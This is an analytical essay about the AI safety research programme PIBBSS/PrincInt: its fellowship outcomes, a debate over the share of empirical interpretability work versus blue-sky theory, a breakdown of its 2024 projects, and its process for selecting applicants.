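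Other fellows came closer. Matthew Lutz, who had studied predatory army ants, looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that infer a community's rules from who follows them, and published the work in 2024. Another 2023 fellow came away thinking some methods from computational neuroscience might not "translate to anything useful in interpretability". This is useful to know but counts slightly against the thesis.

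PIBBSS, which Ammann then ran, was dissatisfied with the output of its first fellowship, in 2022. It judged that between 6 and 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it was in a form others could read. It also regretted attracting so few people from fields like law and political theory. In 2023 it asked each fellow for three written reports and ended the fellowship with a public symposium, and Ammann and Nešić were much happier with the results. The 18 fellows that year had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the first group, though most still studied natural systems and few studied social ones.

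For the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. One described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". Mentors who spent a summer working with the fellows are hardly neutral judges, though, and a good average matters less for a programme that relies on a few big successes. High ratings don't guarantee that PIBBSS will produce another researcher like Shai, and producing one every few years could make it worth the money even if its ratings were mediocre.

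By 2026, PIBBSS listed Anthropic, Google, UK AISI, Oxford and Harvard among the places its alumni had gone, and some had started their own safety organisations. It doesn't say how many of its 73 or more alumni went to each, or how many no longer work on AI safety.

The bigger gap is that nobody has compared the fellows with similar people who didn't take part. PIBBSS believed that the 2022 fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows, mostly because they had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That is plausible, but interest in AI has grown sharply since then, and a neuroscientist who was curious enough to apply might well have found another way into the field. PIBBSS could get a rough answer without much effort by checking what the applicants it narrowly rejected are doing now.

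## Should PIBBSS work more with present-day AI models?

In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd's main reservation about the grant was that PIBBSS might be moving from risky blue-sky research to "more mainstream AI interpretability". The shift might bring in more money, but Kidd thought it would be a mistake, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS seemed the most reputable and competent one.

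The worry had some basis. According to its funding appeal, PIBBSS hired three researchers for the summer to set the affiliateship's technical direction, and all three had worked on interpretability. But so had Adam Shai, Kidd's first example of what PIBBSS does well, so Kidd can't be objecting to interpretability as such. His objection makes more sense if it is to research that other programmes would do anyway.

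In the appeal, PIBBSS also criticizes mainstream interpretability researchers for not trying hard enough to prove themselves wrong. Suppose a researcher finds that part of a network becomes active when the network processes recipes, and labels that part "cooking". It may actually respond to instructions of any kind, which are common in recipes. PIBBSS wants more tests of whether such labels are correct, and it distrusts machine learning's habit of chasing higher benchmark scores. It agrees with purely theoretical groups that safety needs new concepts, but expects experiments to help find them.

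### The case for a few experimenters

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had recently mentored a PIBBSS fellow, thought PIBBSS was very unlikely to do only mechanistic interpretability. The decision was whether to do a bit of it. Bloom suggested that 10–20% of fellows should be experimenters, half of them in interpretability. In a cohort of 12, that means one or two experimenters, probably one of them in interpretability.

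Bloom disagreed with the implication that MATS could do this "mainstream" work just as well, because PIBBSS accepts people whom MATS and similar programmes might reject, and interpretability is young enough to need new ideas. Bloom was moderately confident that very selective programmes lose diversity, since the top 10% of applicants by competence are unlikely to be the 10% with the most unusual backgrounds. This argument is incomplete, because if competence were unrelated to background, a selective programme would admit unusual people at the same rate as everyone else. They become rarer only if the programme's measure of competence counts against them, for example by rewarding experience in machine learning. Many programmes plausibly do this, in which case a physicist who has never trained a neural network would have a better chance at PIBBSS.

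Bloom also thought experimenters improved the fellowship for everyone else. At a PIBBSS retreat, theorists heard second-hand how real models behave, and experimenters picked up ideas from the theorists. Bloom weakly suspected that some debates in AI safety are lopsided because nobody from a relevant subfield takes part. This argument is harder for Kidd to answer, because it would be a reason to include experimenters even if MATS could train the same people. But it only justifies a minority of experimenters, since the theorists have to be there too.

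### Can theory tell whether it is making progress?

Nora Ammann, who no longer ran PIBBSS but sat on its board, traced the change to her own disappointment with some of the research from its first two years. She had been thinking about the reasons since summer 2023, and concluded that theory alone "isn't in a great position to know where to go next", or even whether it is making progress. She had seen many intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced people to turn an abstract idea into something testable. She wants theories good enough that a system designed with them behaves as intended.

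Ammann still wanted PIBBSS to put theory first, and she didn't want it to dismiss a theory just because nobody could test it yet. Working out how to test it would be progress in itself. Computational mechanics, for example, predicted a particular fractal inside a transformer, which Shai and colleagues could have found to be false. Without a prediction of that kind, people can refine a definition of agency for years with no way to tell whether it has improved. Von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship, also thought blue-sky research benefits hugely from close contact with experiments.

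Ammann favoured giving 10–15% of the fellowship to empirical machine learning. She expected the work to be useful and thought the cohort functioned better with that share than it would with 0–5%. She shared Kidd's fear that PIBBSS could lose something essential, but would start to worry about this only above 20%, given that MATS already exists.

She also proposed a way to decide which ideas PIBBSS should support. Engineers grade new technologies by "readiness level", from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for something that works reliably in use. Ammann borrowed the scale for research ideas and wanted PIBBSS to take them from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7. She didn't define each level, but by 5–7 an idea has some early evidence behind it and other researchers are discussing it, so it can get support elsewhere. She knew of very few places where people could quickly test and improve an idea at levels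 1–3.

This answers Kidd better than the percentages do, because an idea that stays at level 1 won't make any AI system safer. It also means PIBBSS's successes will look like the drift Kidd feared. By the time an idea reaches level 6, someone is probably running experiments on language models, and the idea looks much less weird than when it arrived. Kidd should worry if PIBBSS keeps these ideas and stops taking in new ones. Ammann's example was Shai's work, which she admitted was already fairly mature. PIBBSS had yet to show it could do the same for a very early idea.

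### Would PIBBSS admit Darwin?

Lucas Teixeira, by then head of research, denied that PIBBSS was abandoning blue-sky research, which Teixeira defined as the search for new concepts, free from "compromising pressures of short-term applications". Teixeira said it was still PIBBSS's central focus. But they did prefer research that gets immediate feedback from current AI models to the older approach in agent foundations, which starts with philosophy, turns it into mathematics and only then reaches engineering. Teixeira regards current models as stand-ins for future AI, arguably better ones than brains or ant colonies, but thinks researchers go wrong when they forget that the models are only stand-ins.

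Teixeira said this preference had most influenced the first group of affiliates. They didn't want to impose it on everyone, least of all in the fellowship, which they saw as a service to the whole field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main organization working on agent foundations, had recently turned towards policy and public communication. Teixeira thought this strengthened the case for hosting research they wouldn't have chosen.

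Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked Teixeira how they read the history of science. Scholl agreed that most work that founded a new field had involved evidence from the world somehow, but often in ways that looked nothing like the normal science and engineering of the time. Scholl found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon saying they depended on immediate feedback from present-day systems. Darwin gathered evidence for about twenty years before publishing his theory of evolution. Carnot helped found thermodynamics by working out the limits of an ideal heat engine that nobody could build. Shannon's mathematical theory of communication applies to any channel, whatever it is made of. These examples raise the question of whether PIBBSS would accept similar researchers today.

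Teixeira thought it would, and agreed with most of what Scholl said about history, though they may have differed over how strange these methods looked to other scientists. Teixeira was arguing against a different view, that researchers need long periods of philosophy before they start experimenting because nobody has a superintelligent AI to study. Teixeira wasn't an expert on the history, but would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't gained from the industry of their day.

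Carnot and Shannon surely did learn from existing machines. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Carnot wrote about them, and Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm. But learning from existing machines isn't the same as getting quick feedback from them. Carnot didn't find his theory by adjusting an engine and seeing what happened. Teixeira also doesn't address Darwin, the hardest case for their argument. Darwin learned a lot from pigeon breeders, but he couldn't run an experiment to watch pigeons evolve from their ancestors.

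Teixeira recommended three books that had shaped their views:

- Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists made reliable thermometers when they had no reliable thermometer to check them against. They used rough measurements to improve their idea of temperature, then used the better idea to improve the measurements.
- Friedrich Steinle's *Exploratory Experiments* is about early research on electromagnetism, in which people varied their experiments widely, looking for regularities, and had to invent new concepts to describe what they found.
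- Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* argues that experiments do much more than test theories, and that being able to use something to change other things is a good reason to believe it exists.

Chang's book offers the closest parallel, since AI researchers have no agreed measure of agency or of a model's goals. The parallel is a good reason to start measuring before the concepts are clear. But the inventors of the thermometer could experiment on heat itself, while AI researchers can't yet experiment on much more capable models. Teixeira still has to show that lessons from today's models will carry over to those, and Scholl could fairly reply that an unusual theorist might understand more than an experimenter can.

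The practical disagreement is mostly about the affiliateship. Teixeira explained that the fellowship takes more risks than the affiliateship, with a selection committee and mentors who make the final choice. The affiliateship follows the tastes of Teixeira and the small team who advise the affiliates. A modern Darwin might therefore get three months in the fellowship but struggle to get the longer affiliateship, which he would need much more because he works slowly.

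Teixeira's later writing is slightly more applied. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, which Teixeira co-wrote, argues for "use-inspired basic research", which seeks fundamental understanding with a clear purpose in mind. The proposed purpose is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper argues that nobody can yet make one for a sufficiently advanced AI, so basic and applied scientists should coordinate their work. This is a sensible way to choose among theories. It would suit Carnot, who wanted better engines, but it is harder to identify a practical use that would have inspired Darwin.

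### What did the 2024 fellows work on?

The 2024 fellowship ended the same month Kidd published the reservation, so the twelve projects PIBBSS lists for it are a fair test of whether PIBBSS was already changing. The table below counts a project as empirical if its description reports measurements or experiments on existing AI models. The second row covers projects about today's models, or about how people train them, whose descriptions include no experiment.

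| Type of project | Projects | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Beliefs of language models as they reason (Sosis); cooperation among language models (Vallinder); features inside models (Clarke) | 3 | 25% |
| About today's models, no experiment described | Planning software for safer AI agents (Martinez Suñé); how models learn from their prompts (Bauer); noise in training (Erickson); signs of consciousness (McLean) | 4 | 33% |
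| Neither | Causality at different levels of abstraction (Wache); concepts of mind and agency (Bagiński); measures of emergence (Spychala); statistics of "singular" models (Liokumovich); preparation for journalism (Raviv) | 5 | 42% |

The empirical share is above the 10–15% that Ammann wanted and just over the 20% at which she would start to worry. With only twelve fellows, though, reclassifying one empirical project would bring the share down to 17%. The symposium programme from PIBBSS (2024) also includes a thirteenth speaker, Nischal Mainali, who presented mathematical models of how AI systems learn from their prompts. Adding his project to the second row makes the empirical share 23%. But the descriptions are short, and some of the other projects in that row may have involved experiments. If Martinez Suñé, Bauer and Erickson all ran experiments, half of the twelve projects were empirical.

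Only Matthew Clarke's project is clearly mainstream interpretability, and it fits Bloom's proposal almost exactly. Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate "features". He found that some features tend to appear together, although people often treat them as independent. Bloom had hoped outsiders would question common assumptions in much this way.

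Some of the projects on current models were also quite weird. Aron Vallinder put groups of language models into economic games to see when stable habits of cooperation would evolve, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. His project is closer to PIBBSS's founding idea than much of agent foundations is. Euan McLean proposed experiments to look for consciousness in language models.

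Kidd was right about PIBBSS's direction. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 projects engaged more with current machine learning than those of 2023, and it planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for 2025. Although seven of the twelve projects were about today's models, only one was clearly mainstream interpretability, so the number of projects about today's models is a poor measure of what Kidd feared.

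### What has PrincInt offered since?

For 2025, PIBBSS again invited people who study complex and intelligent behaviour in nature and society, along with mathematicians, philosophers and engineers. It then reserved up to six places for research on cooperation between AI systems, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation. For these places, PIBBSS wanted people who already knew about cooperation, collective behaviour or systems with many agents. The foundation therefore influenced the choice of topics, but it pushed PIBBSS towards social science rather than interpretability.

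Other new programmes were more mathematical. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a six-week residency with the research organisation Iliad offered mathematicians and physicists $6,000 to $15,000 to develop a research proposal. In 2026 the residency grew into a month-long course and a three-month fellowship, which Iliad runs with PrincInt's help.

The Fields Institute posts are about the mathematical foundations of interpretability. PrincInt lists topics such as tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and adapting a method that physicists use to describe the same system at different scales. The posts pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year and last two years, which is the top of Kidd's ideal range for training Connectors. PrincInt now offers the long support Kidd wanted, but in the area where he feared it would concentrate. The work is not typical interpretability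 research, though, and few other organisations would hire a geometer to do it.

The fellowship has stayed broad. PrincInt named economics and political theory among the fields it wanted for summer 2026, and for the Cape Town winter fellowship PIBBSS added linguistics, media studies and "the humanities more broadly". These lists come from calls for applicants, and the mix of fellows selected may differ.

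Pure theory also has a place at PIBBSS. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, a list of posts about the organisation, includes a January 2026 call from Vanessa Kosoy for fellows to work on the "learning-theoretic agenda", a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Kosoy asked for people who had already proved original theorems. In its appeal, PIBBSS had named this agenda among the purely theoretical approaches it tended to disagree with about the value of experiments. Teixeira had promised to make room for research outside their own taste, and PIBBSS did so by including Kosoy as a mentor. But Kosoy's fellows had to choose from a list of projects, so the arrangement supported Kosoy's unusual ideas more than the fellows' own.

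### How does PIBBSS choose people?

Kidd's second reservation was about selection. MATS had found it hard to choose mentors and applicants, and Kidd suspected that choosing a portfolio of blue-sky research would be even harder. This concern prompted the request that PIBBSS publish its methods.

Dušan Nešić, who ran operations, described the process in reply. Board members, alumni, mentors and others who know PIBBSS well read each applicant's CV and letter. Applicants who pass this first stage do a work trial, in which they write a research proposal and summarise existing research. PIBBSS then interviews them and looks for a suitable mentor before making its decision. It had raised its standards as more people applied, so about the same number passed the first stage in each of the previous two years. Nešić thought the system worked at that size but would need to be more robust if the fellowship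 grew.

PIBBSS chose affiliates differently, through personal recommendations and small public rounds. It had very few places and wanted people with a proven record of excellent research. It had also started "Horizon Scanning", an internal project to report on research areas and find promising people in them. This process may find strong researchers, but it is unlikely to find someone with a strange idea and no contacts in AI safety.

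Nešić describes who reads the applications but not how the readers settle disagreements, which matters a lot for weird ideas. Suppose four reviewers score two applicants out of 10. One gets 7 from everybody, and the other gets two 10s and two 3s. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5, but a programme that depends on a few big successes might do better with the second. PIBBSS could let one enthusiastic reviewer put an applicant through. Leaving the final choice to mentors, as Teixeira said the fellowship does, may have a similar effect, but only for applicants who reach that stage.

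Von Stengel shared Kidd's wish for more public feedback but didn't want it to come only from AI safety people. Academics often study the same basic questions for other reasons, and von Stengel thought the field lacked a venue that put basic research first. In von Stengel's view, Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team was one of the places that best combined academic and tech culture, although its beliefs were somewhat at odds with those of effective altruism, the movement behind much of AI safety's funding. Kidd had praised PIBBSS for being aligned with effective altruism, but a programme that wants weird ideas may need some reviewers who don't share that alignment.

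PIBBSS now gives applicants a clear outline of the process. For the Cape Town fellowship, it asked for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional work samples. Applicants then had up to three rounds of interviews, in which they discussed their interests, developed a proposal and met possible mentors. The call doesn't explain how reviewers score applications or how PIBBSS decides how much theory, experiment or social science to include in a cohort. Kidd most wanted outsiders to see this part of the process.
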